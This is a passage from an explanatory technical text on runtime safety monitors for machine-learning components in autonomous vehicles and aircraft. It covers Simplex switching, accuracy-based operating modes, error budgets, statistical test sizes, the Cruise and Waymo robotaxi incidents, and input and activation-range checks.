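Every row uses the same formula, so the result depends on which braking value the engineers consider reasonable. Raising it from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly halves the distance, which affects traffic as well as safety. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could carry about 1,590 cars an hour at the longer distance and 2,670 at the shorter one.

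A wrong assumption about braking can lead to a crash. Suppose the engineers assume the rear car can brake at 6 m/s² and it follows at 22 metres, but the road is wet and it manages only 4 m/s². If the front car then brakes as hard as it can, the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. The monitor would have raised no alarm beforehand, because the rear car was at the distance the engineers had declared safe.

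Limits also depend on one another. With braking at 4 m/s², the minimum distance is 14.1 metres when both cars travel at 10 m/s and 79.1 metres at 30 m/s. A fixed 40-metre minimum would be needlessly strict in town and dangerous on a motorway. A monitor has to check speed and distance together, preferably with a braking value that suits the weather.

For many systems, nobody can write down the boundary so neatly. Müller and colleagues describe a method that uses simulations to search for it. The result is a barrier certificate, a function whose value separates safe states from unsafe ones. If the function can only decrease as the system moves, a system that starts on the safe side can't cross to the unsafe side. The method's developers verify the function after finding it, but they demonstrated the method only on a problem with few variables.

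Müller and colleagues note that a framework for generating safety rules from margins requires trusted sources of information. If a camera model estimates that the car in front is 45 metres away when it is 35, the following-distance check passes even though the car is too close. Engineers can add a margin for measurement error or take the distance from a separate sensor such as radar.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

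A limit is useful only if the system can still do something when it reaches the limit. An alarm that sounds when the bumpers touch comes too late. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds this requirement into the design. It has three parts:

- A complex controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. It may contain a neural network.
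- A simple controller performs worse, but engineers understand it well enough to show that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting states.
- A decision module watches the system and hands control to the simple controller before the system leaves that set.

The last part means that the switching point lies well within the safe region, away from its edge. In the car-following example, the edge is a collision. Suppose the simple controller only brakes, at 4 m/s². With both cars at 20 m/s, it can prevent a collision if the gap is 40.4 metres but not, in the worst case, if the gap is 35 metres. The decision module must therefore switch at a gap of 40.4 metres or more, even though a 35-metre gap is not itself a collision and usually won't lead to one. The 0.5-second response time must include the time the decision module takes to notice the problem and switch.

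Because the simple controller determines the switching point, a better one gives the complex controller more freedom. If the engineers could show that emergency braking always reaches 6 m/s², the complex controller could follow at 22 metres. Improving the simple controller may increase availability more than improving the monitor would.

Müller and colleagues describe a drone that applies the same principle when it loses its position signal. The drone keeps flying by estimating its position from a model of its own motion, and the uncertainty in that estimate grows every second. A monitor calculates the furthest the drone could have strayed. When that worst case would break a safety limit, such as the distance to an obstacle, the drone begins a preset manoeuvre to recover the signal. The calculation includes the uncertainty the manoeuvre will add, so the drone starts early enough to complete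 it. The method depends on the wind and other disturbances being similar to those the drone's developers recorded beforehand.

Another version in the same review mixes the outputs of the two controllers and adjusts the weights to the situation. This can make driving smoother, but the case for Simplex depends on a controller that engineers have verified, and that verification does not automatically extend to a mixture. Müller and colleagues point out that mixing assumes that the two controllers together cover every scenario and that the system chooses the right weights even in new situations.

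Simplex also assumes that the decision module has an accurate estimate of the system's state. If both controllers and the decision module rely on one camera, fog affects all three at once. A monitor for a perception model therefore needs either another source of information or a way to detect when conditions are too bad for the camera.

### Tying operating modes to a model's accuracy

Engineers can measure how accurate a sign-reading model is in fog, although no formula gives that accuracy. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, from the universities of York and Oxford, did this for a neural network that reads speed signs. They degraded the images in controlled steps, measured the model's accuracy at each step, and trained a second network to recognise when conditions had become too bad.

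They used 4,110 small test images from a German collection of traffic signs, showing seven speed limits from 30 to 120 km/h. On the original images the model was 98 per cent accurate. Vardal and colleagues then chose two ways in which weather or a dirty lens might spoil an image. For haze, they mixed each pixel with a uniform colour:

New pixel = (1 − *ε*) × old pixel + *ε* × haze colour

With *ε* at 0 the image is unchanged, and with *ε* at 1 only the haze colour remains. For blur, they replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. They used five levels of each effect, including none, and after looking at the results they capped haze at 0.8 and blur at 0.6 to keep the images realistic. Applying all 25 combinations of haze and blur to each of the 4,110 images produced 25 degraded datasets with 102,750 images in total.

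The model's accuracy on each dataset determined what a car should do in those conditions:

| Model's accuracy on the dataset | Operating mode | Number of datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent or more | Normal operation | 15 |
| From 40 to 70 per cent | Limited top speed | 7 |
| Below 40 per cent | Hand over to a human or stop | 3 |

This is a safe region with haze and blur as its two variables. The middle mode resembles the National Academies' suggestion that a vehicle should slow down when its confidence is low. If a sign becomes readable at 40 metres, a car has two seconds to read it at 20 m/s and four seconds at 10 m/s. The extra time allows more images, but they help less than independent images would because they all show the same fog.

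The values of *ε* are unknown when a car is on the road, so Vardal and colleagues trained a second network to predict the operating mode from the degraded image. They used 82,200 images for training and 20,550 for testing. This monitor predicted the correct mode for 92 per cent of the images.

That result is promising, but the experiment's design limits what it shows. Fifteen of the 25 datasets belong to normal operation, so a monitor that always chose "normal" would be right 60 per cent of the time. Vardal and colleagues also shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets. Each photograph existed in 25 versions, so the monitor had almost certainly trained on other versions of the photographs in its test. Its accuracy on new signs could well be lower. The haze and blur were artificial and covered each image evenly, whereas real fog and raindrops are uneven.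 Vardal and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and say that they did not tune the network extensively.

The overall accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although choosing "normal" in conditions that require a stop is much worse than slowing down unnecessarily. The monitor assesses conditions rather than individual readings, so in light haze it can correctly choose normal operation while the model misreads a sign.

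The cut-offs of 70 and 40 per cent deserve the most caution because Vardal and colleagues assumed them for the sake of the example. Elsewhere in the paper, they illustrate the method with 90 per cent for normal operation and 20 per cent for an emergency stop. If the model were 75 per cent accurate in a particular kind of fog, the car would drive normally under the first pair but not the second. At 30 per cent accuracy, it would have to stop under the first pair but could continue in a restricted mode under the second.

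Neither pair of cut-offs is based on an estimate of harm. A cut-off of 70 per cent allows normal driving in conditions where the model misreads three signs in ten, 15 times its error rate on clear images. Whether that is acceptable depends on what else in the car would catch a misread sign. Vardal and colleagues expect developers to take the real cut-offs from a safety analysis of the whole system. They warn that with badly placed cut-offs, the monitor would miss dangerous conditions or give so many false warnings that people ignore it or turn it off. One remedy they suggest is to require several high-risk images in a row before the monitor gives a warning.

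### A car that moved when it should have stayed put

The last row of the table lists stopping as the safe choice. Two events in San Francisco show that how safe stopping is depends on where a car stops, how it gets there and how many other cars do the same.

The robotaxi in Koopman and Widen's example of a dragged pedestrian belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, another car threw a woman into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

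The robotaxi was following its design. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software would either pull out of traffic or stay still after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case it misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the robotaxi tried to pull over. The engineering consultancy Exponent identified a map error as a contributing factor, in findings Cruise later published. The software did not register that the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere further to pull over.

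Stopping at the roadside is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but if a person is under the car, any movement is dangerous, so stopping in the lane is safer. Koopman reconstructed the robotaxi's movements from reports commissioned by Cruise and found that the woman's legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. It stopped the manoeuvre only because a wheel was slipping. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

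The software therefore chose its fallback based on uncertain perception, without any further check. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help and shouldn't move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He suspects that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane quickly.

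Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. It estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or one to ten times per 100 million miles. American traffic causes about one death over that distance. The two figures count different kinds of harm, but the estimated frequency was high enough for this one fault in one fallback to matter when assessing the vehicle's total risk.

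### Cars that stayed put when they should have moved

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer.

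Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that this worked without notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number and answers took longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) described cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

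Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stops rather than vehicles, since fewer than 900 vehicles were in the area.

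The cars caused harm by blocking emergency responders. According to SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold.

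Waiting for confirmation is a sensible fallback for one car on an ordinary day, because the wait is short and other drivers can get around the car. Waymo introduced this rule as a precaution when its service was new, and it worked in smaller power cuts. During a large power cut, hundreds of cars needed help at the same time for the same reason.

An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 400 cars each ask once every 40 minutes, 10 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut makes each car ask once every 10 minutes, 40 requests arrive each minute, and at first the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. Every waiting car is following its rules correctly. A safety analysis of one car at a time would miss the problem because it would assume a prompt answer. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined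 to disclose how many remote operators the company has per vehicle.

The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School (Stanford CIS) noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free certain cars first. That is hard to organise if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent. Whether a stopped car is in a safe state can therefore depend on what the rest of the fleet is doing.

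Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but more cars will cross junctions with dead signals without confirmation, and any errors that a remote worker would have caught will go uncorrected.

A collision makes very different demands on remote staff than the power cut did. Koopman's advice to wait for remote help is practical after a collision because collisions are rare and seldom involve many robotaxis at once, so a small team can respond quickly. A power cut, a flood or a failed mobile network can affect the whole fleet within minutes. In such events, a car needs a fallback that works even if nobody answers, such as leaving the junction and parking on a side street.

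## Turning a risk target into an error budget

A risk target is expressed in injuries or deaths, but a monitor can only accept or reject outputs. Engineers connect the two with an error budget, the highest rate of missed errors compatible with the acceptable residual risk. They work backwards from the harm, through the events that lead to it, to the model's output. This can produce a simple rule for a laser sensor, but for a camera it produces a rate, and one of the numbers used to calculate that rate may be little better than a guess.

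### Starting from the hazards

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone. *SMOF* presents a method for generating a monitor's rules from such an analysis. Mathilde Machin and colleagues at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, developed the method for machines such as industrial robots that must not collide with humans.

*Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) describes the framework's use on a mobile platform with an arm. Analysts apply guide words such as "no" or "later" to each step of the robot's task. For example, if the robot presents its gripper to a person later than planned, the person may have stopped paying attention and the gripper could hit them. If the robot plans a movement without keeping a box level, parts could fall on someone.

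The analysis produced 100 entries that could cause harm, and the researchers derived 13 conditions that must always hold. One is that the arm must not extend beyond the platform's footprint while the platform moves. The monitor can measure speed and arm position, and it engages the brakes or locks the arm at a margin before the limit. The rules must also let the robot reach every harmless state, because a robot whose brakes were never released couldn't do its work.

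A camera model makes the last step much harder. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a car's emergency braking system, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to both but can't distinguish them, and a car that stopped for everything the laser detected would be nearly unusable. The camera image contains the difference, but nobody can write a rule about pixel values that identifies pedestrians. The monitor therefore has to check the model that finds them. Since it can't determine whether any single detection is right, the requirement becomes a limit on how often the model and monitor together may be wrong.

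Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, outline the conversion for stop signs. They start with the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, which could be set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles to get the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so they then require the model to detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The distance has to leave enough room to stop comfortably, even in bad road conditions.

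A per-frame detection requirement has to hold for each sign separately. Suppose 20 stop signs each appear in the same number of frames. A model that detects 19 of them in every frame and never detects the twentieth scores 95 per cent overall, but the car drives past one stop sign in 20. Paterson and colleagues also limit false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, that limit would still allow a false stop sign about every ten seconds, so the car has to combine several frames before it brakes.

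### A budget for the sign reader

Suppose an improved version of the invented speed-sign reader reads 20 signs an hour and misreads 2 per cent of them. One in 10,000 misreadings that the car acts on causes harm. The developers have allotted this function one harm per million hours out of the total risk they accept.

At one harm per 10,000 acted-on misreadings, the car may act on 10,000 misreadings in a million hours, or one every 100 hours. It reads 2,000 signs in that time. The error budget is therefore one missed error in 2,000 readings, or 5 in 10,000. As a formula:

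Error budget = target harms per hour ÷ (readings per hour × harms per acted-on misreading)

= 0.000001 ÷ (20 × 0.0001) = 0.0005

The model misreads 200 signs in 10,000. If only 5 of those errors may get past the monitor, the monitor must catch at least 97.5 per cent of the model's errors.

The developers can count signs and measure the model's error rate. The share of misreadings that cause harm is much harder to find. It depends on how far the wrong limit is from the right one, whether the driver notices, and whether anyone is crossing the road. Simulations can help, but they need their own assumptions about how often people step into the road. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which has a large effect on the result:

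| Acted-on misreadings that cause harm | Error budget per 10,000 readings | Share of errors the monitor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 2.5 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 | 25 per cent |

At 1 in 400,000, the car would meet the target without a monitor. At 1 in 1,000, the monitor would have to catch 399 of every 400 errors. The three runway monitors described earlier caught a little under half of the model's errors between them, so even the bottom row would be demanding for a similar monitor. Developers who are unsure of the harm fraction should use the pessimistic end of its range or look for ways to lower it, such as limiting how quickly the car speeds up after a new sign.

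The calculation also assumes that rejections are harmless. If the monitor rejects one reading in ten, the car uses its fallback twice an hour, or two million times in a million hours. One harm per two million rejections would then use up the entire target. A fallback that keeps the old limit of 80 at the edge of a village has the same effect as misreading the 30 sign as 80, so the developers have to reserve part of the target for harm caused by the fallback.

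### Why the missed share belongs to one model

The monitor's percentage depends on the model it is checking. If retraining cut the sign reader's error rate from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the developers could not assume that the monitor would still miss 2.5 per cent of errors, so they could not count on missed errors falling from five in 10,000 readings to one.

That only works if the remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old ones. Suppose 180 of the 200 misreadings in 10,000 came from blurred images, and the monitor caught them all. The other 20 came from stickers on signs, and the monitor missed 5 of them. Retraining on blurred images removes 160 misreadings and leaves 20 of each kind. The monitor still misses 5, now 12.5 per cent of the errors, so the car acts on as many misreadings as before even though the model makes only a fifth as many. If retraining also raised the number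 of sticker errors from 20 to 32, the monitor would miss about 8, and the car would exceed its error budget even though the model did far better in testing.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) looked for this effect in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car using camera images. A separate monitor without machine learning tracked obstacles with a laser scanner and could brake in an emergency. The researchers saved five versions of the network as training progressed and tested each in 2,400 scenarios with varying routes and traffic.

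They first ran each scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same run with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. This showed which of the network's crashes the monitor could prevent. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share of crashes prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
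|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Second | 0.50 | 76 per cent | 0.120 |
| Standard | Fifth | 0.29 | 57 per cent | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75 per cent | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60 per cent | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, the extra training cut the network's own crashes by 26 per cent but raised the complete car's crashes by 18 per cent. The network had learned to handle many of the situations that the monitor could also handle, and the remaining crashes were harder to prevent. Someone who assumed that the monitor still worked as well as it had with the second version would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, averaged over all four traffic levels, but the actual figure was 0.174.

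The network and the monitor used different sensors, which is good practice, yet the monitor's success still depended on the network. Separate sensors prevent some shared failures, such as those caused by a dirty lens, but the network still affects which situations the monitor has to handle.

Even with the best network, the simulated car crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres when it had no monitor. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real cars. The experiment also left out crashes that the monitor might cause by braking unnecessarily. Even if the effect is rare, developers have to test the model and monitor together after every change to the model. For the sign reader, that means measuring the missed share again on the new model's errors.

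### The same error at different speeds

A single budget also hides differences between situations. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Dreossi and colleagues, who found that an obstacle detector's errors endangered a car only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

Suppose a camera model detects a stationary car only when it is 30 metres away. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s stops in 17.5 metres, so the late detection does no damage. At 20 m/s the car needs 60 metres to stop, so it hits the stationary one at about 56 km/h. An analysis that counts detection errors gives this error the same weight in both cases, although it causes a collision only in the second.

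Similarly, reading a 30 sign as 80 does little harm in a traffic jam, where the car can't speed up. The invented harm fraction of 1 in 10,000 could be an average across very different roads. Suppose a tenth of the signs the system reads are in villages, where 1 in 1,000 acted-on misreadings causes harm, and the rest are on roads where the figure is 1 in 100,000. The average is then about 1 in 9,200, and villages account for 92 per cent of the harm.

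With one budget for all roads, the monitor may miss about 2.3 per cent of errors. With separate budgets, it could miss 1 per cent in villages and 15 per cent elsewhere and still meet the target, assuming that the model misreads 2 per cent of signs on both kinds of road. The car would act on nearly six times as many misreadings in total, but on fewer in villages, where they are dangerous. The monitor could then use a more lenient threshold on most roads and raise far fewer false alarms.

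To do this, the car has to detect which kind of road it is on. If it mistakes a village for open country, it applies the lenient threshold where it should apply the strict one. A map or the current speed is a better basis for this decision than another reading from the same camera. Ferreira and colleagues consider it promising to use a system's hazard analysis to identify the conditions in which an error is dangerous, and to build monitors for those conditions.

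### Estimating risk during operation

Separate budgets for villages and open roads still rely on calculations made in advance. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates the risk repeatedly while the system is running. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers draw to show how a threat can turn into an accident. The diagram has threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and the consequences on the right, with barriers between them that may stop the sequence.

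In their main example, a simulated car approaches a pedestrian or another vehicle. The first barrier is the neural network that drives the car, which should slow down. If it doesn't, the car approaches too fast, and a second barrier, automatic emergency braking with radar, should stop it. For each threat:

Collision rate = rate of the threat × probability that the network fails × probability that emergency braking fails

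The two probabilities change with the conditions. Hartsell and colleagues ran simulations to estimate how blurred or blocked cameras, unfamiliar images, rain and radar faults affected each barrier. During a drive, monitors report the current conditions and the software recalculates the collision rate.

This can matter for an error budget when it rains. The simulated radar became noisier as rain increased, and emergency braking failed about 17 per cent of the time in little or no rain but more than 94 per cent of the time in the heaviest rain. To keep the collision rate the same in the heaviest rain, a budget for the network's errors that relied on the dry-weather figure would have to shrink to less than a fifth of its size. Stopping the car might be easier, and Hartsell and colleagues suggest it as a response when the estimated risk exceeds a limit.

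They compared their estimates with the collisions in 608 simulated runs. The estimates fitted the results better than a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, even though that constant was the true average of those runs. The estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision a minute and tended to be too low at lower rates. Where the method estimated 0.4 collisions a minute, the trend line through the lower-risk runs gives about 0.5. Underestimating is the more dangerous error, and real cars operate at collision rates far below any in the experiment.

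The formula multiplies the two failure probabilities, which assumes that the barriers fail independently given the measured conditions. Software that measures rain can account for its effect on both barriers, but not for an unmeasured cause, such as an oddly shaped vehicle that both the network and the radar handle badly. Terrosi and colleagues' result also applies here, because retraining the network could change how often emergency braking succeeds. The estimates for both barriers would then need new simulations.

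The monitors that supplied the risk calculation also raised the time for each driving decision from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, although the calculation itself took only 0.3 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels almost 4 metres in the extra time.

### What a test without errors can establish

Once the developers have a budget, they need evidence that the model and monitor stay within it. The simplest test is to collect labelled readings and count the missed errors. If the true rate of missed errors is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent readings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 per cent when *p* equals the budget:

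*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3 ÷ *p* when *p* is small

To show that it meets a budget of 5 in 10,000, the sign reader needs about 6,000 readings without a missed error. If the true rate were at or above the budget, a test of that size would show no missed errors at most one time in 20. The stricter budget in the first row of the harm table would need about 60,000 readings, and the looser one about 600.

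Even a system with half the missed errors the budget allows, 2.5 in 10,000 readings, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 6,000 readings without a missed error. A single missed error doesn't prove that the system is over budget, but the developers then need a larger sample and a different formula, which a later section covers.

The readings also have to be independent and come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Forty frames of one sign count as roughly one reading, because whatever spoils the first frame probably spoils the rest. Passing the same sign every morning adds little. Readings from a dry summer are not evidence of how the system will perform in snow. After retraining, the old readings no longer count as evidence unless the developers run the new model on the recorded images and check the monitor's decisions again. That costs much less than driving the roads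 again, though a team that keeps adjusting its model to the same 6,000 images will eventually overfit it.

Demonstrating the harm target directly takes far longer. At one harm per million hours, the same rule requires about 3 million hours of driving without harm, which would take 1,000 cars running day and night about four months. The car collects 6,000 readings in 300 hours. This test is 10,000 times shorter because it assumes that one in 10,000 acted-on misreadings causes harm, so it supports the harm target only if that assumption is right. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the car can pass the test and still cause ten times the acceptable harm.

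### How many miles would settle it

The same problem arises for whole vehicles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, through driving alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate at the time (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

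Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes more miles, because the developers have to distinguish two rates that may be close. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists three published estimates: RAND, where Kalra and Paddock worked, gave 5 billion miles for a 20 per cent improvement, Volvo gave 5 billion for 50 per cent, and Mobileye gave 30 billion for 99.9 per cent. It criticises all three for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes, so the rough size of the totals is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

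*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything developers know before a car goes on the road. Including that earlier evidence can reduce the required mileage considerably. Suppose engineers are already 90 per cent sure that a car's death rate is practically zero, and otherwise expect it to equal the human rate of 1.09. About 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the original figure, would then make them 95 per cent sure. But someone has to justify the 90 per cent, and the reduction shrinks once deaths occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares several ways of including earlier evidence and finds that the mileage remains prohibitive in its examples with deaths.

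How much a driverless fleet's mileage up to 2026 can show about a harm depends mostly on how common that harm is. In 2013, American traffic caused about 77 injuries per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet's crashes injured 40 people over the same distance, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, provided that the roads and the way of counting injuries were comparable.

At the American death rate for early 2026, the fleet would have about one death in 100 million miles. A fleet no safer than the average driver would therefore have a 36 per cent chance of recording none. A record of no deaths over that distance rules out only rates above 3 per 100 million miles, about three times the human average. Showing that the fleet matches the current average would take 294 million miles without a death, and showing that it meets the EU's indicative figure of one death per 10 million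 hours would take about 900 million at 30 mph.

A low injury rate makes a low death rate more plausible but doesn't prove it. A fleet that avoids many minor collisions in city traffic could still have a rare fault that kills someone at high speed. The total also includes miles driven under different software versions. Adding them up assumes that each new version is at least as safe as the last, but this may not be true of a retrained model, even if it drives better by itself.

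A fleet's record is even weaker evidence about a single monitor. A fleet may drive millions of miles without harm because its sign reader is good, because its maps already contain the speed limits, or because other drivers get out of the way. To find out whether the sign reader stays within its budget, the developers have to label its readings and count the errors the monitor accepted.

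## Checking outputs against reasonable values

The monitor of the invented speed-sign reader has to catch 97.5 per cent of the model's misreadings to stay within its error budget. The obvious first checks are for outputs that can't be right, such as a limit of 800 km/h, and outputs produced in conditions for which nobody tested the model. These checks need few resources, and an engineer can explain each one to a regulator. But they accept any wrong value that looks reasonable, and every extra check adds false alarms.

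### Limits on values and on conditions

A monitor can detect some wrong outputs because they are physically impossible. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes a NASA monitor for a neural network that keeps an uncrewed aircraft on the centre line of a runway as it taxis. The network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The monitor raises an alarm if either estimate is unreasonably large or changes erratically. For example, an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s can't move more than 5 metres sideways in a second, so if the estimated offset goes from 2 to 10 metres in that time, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. Physical limits can't reveal an error that is physically possible, such as a steady estimate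 of 2 metres when the true offset is 6.

Limits on operating conditions apply to the situation the model is working in. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor they built at the German Aerospace Center for a camera model that looks for people on a landing pad before an air taxi lands. The monitor accepts the model's output only when the aircraft is 20 to 50 metres above the ground, moving at up to 10 m/s and inside a mapped part of an airfield, with the camera within 10 degrees of its normal angle. Height matters because a person seen from higher up covers fewer pixels.

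The aircraft itself may fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s, so a flight that leaves the model's range can continue without the person detector. However, any aircraft that lands must pass through the last 20 metres, where the monitor treats the model's output as unreliable, so protecting someone who walks onto the pad at that point requires another safeguard. The limits also can't catch errors the model makes in permitted conditions, or problems that nobody thought to list.

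### Agreement over time and between sensors

In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) argue that one wrong output seldom causes an accident, because engineers design systems so that no single failure can. They worry more about persistent errors, and propose checking recent and near-future values as well as the present one. An output that swings back and forth may be about to fail, and one that is heading steadily towards a limit will soon cross it.

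The NASA monitor checks for oscillation and for estimates that don't change at all for a long time. A rolling aircraft always drifts a little, so a constant estimate suggests that the camera or the software has frozen. For object detectors, Ferreira and colleagues describe a check for flicker, since a real pedestrian doesn't vanish and reappear in successive frames.

These checks miss consistent errors. If the hypothetical sign reader reads a 50 sign as 80 in every frame, its outputs all agree with each other. The engineers also can't require speed limits to change smoothly, because a road's limit can drop from 80 to 30 at a single sign.

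A second sensor can expose a steady error. In examples from Ferreira and colleagues, a laser scanner checks the shapes a camera model has found, and a second camera helps reveal objects the first one missed. They note that this works mainly for geometric tasks. A laser can confirm that there is a flat plate on a pole ahead, but not what number is painted on it. A digital map can supply the number, though the map will be wrong at new roadworks. Two sensors can also fail together, as two cameras do in the same fog.

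### Ranges of image properties

The runway monitor that Dario and colleagues tested rejects images that look unusual, and they modelled that check on the German one. Torens and colleagues asked specialists in machine perception which properties of an image to measure, and settled on four, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey level.
- Saturation is the average strength of colour, which haze reduces.
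- Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of pixels at each of 256 levels, divided by its maximum of 8. A uniformly grey image scores 0.
- Edge amount is the share of pixels that stand out sharply from their neighbours.

They calculated each property for every training image, fitted a smooth curve, and looked for the extremes with too little training data to trust the model. A new image fails if any of its properties falls in one of these extremes. To catch images with an unusual combination of ordinary values, they also used a distance measure that accounts for how the properties normally vary together.

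Brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount capture very little of what is in an image. Randomly rearranging all the pixels in an image of a runway would make the runway unrecognisable without changing the first three, although the edge amount would probably reveal the change. Ferreira and colleagues consider input checks good at finding sensor defects and changes in weather or lighting, but poor at finding unfamiliar kinds of object. For example, a dog on the road barely changes the brightness of the image.

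Kaakai and Raffi tried a similar check at a Renault plant, where a model inspects photographs of welds. Their monitor rejects images that are too dark, too bright or too blurred. The French testing laboratory LNE evaluated it on 11,000 images. It flagged 90 to 100 per cent of the badly degraded ones, depending on the type of degradation, but 21 to 32 per cent of its alarms were for images with little or nothing wrong. That share would be higher in a factory where bad images are rarer than in the evaluation. LNE judged the monitor by whether the images were degraded, so the results don't show how many of the model's errors it would catch.

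### Boxes around internal values

A neural network turns an image into an answer through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Box abstraction records the ranges of these numbers when the model is working properly and rejects outputs that fall outside them. The method comes from Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, in *Outside the Box* (2019). With the addition that Dario and colleagues made in step 2, it works as follows:

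1. Run the trained model on its training images and record the numbers in a chosen layer, usually one near the output.
2. Discard the numbers from images that the model got wrong.
3. Sort the rest by the model's answer, and divide each answer's numbers into clusters of similar cases.
4. For each cluster, find the smallest and largest value of each number. Together these ranges form a box.
5. In operation, accept an output only if its numbers lie inside one of the boxes for that answer.

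The clusters in step 3 matter because a single box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose the invented sign reader's chosen layer produces only two numbers. When it correctly reads an 80 sign, both numbers lie between 1 and 2 by day and between 6 and 7 at night. A single box around all cases runs from 1 to 7 in each direction and has an area of 36, while separate boxes for day and night have a total area of 2. An image that produces 4 and 4, unlike anything in training, would fall inside the single box and pass the check, but it would fall outside both of the smaller boxes and be rejected.

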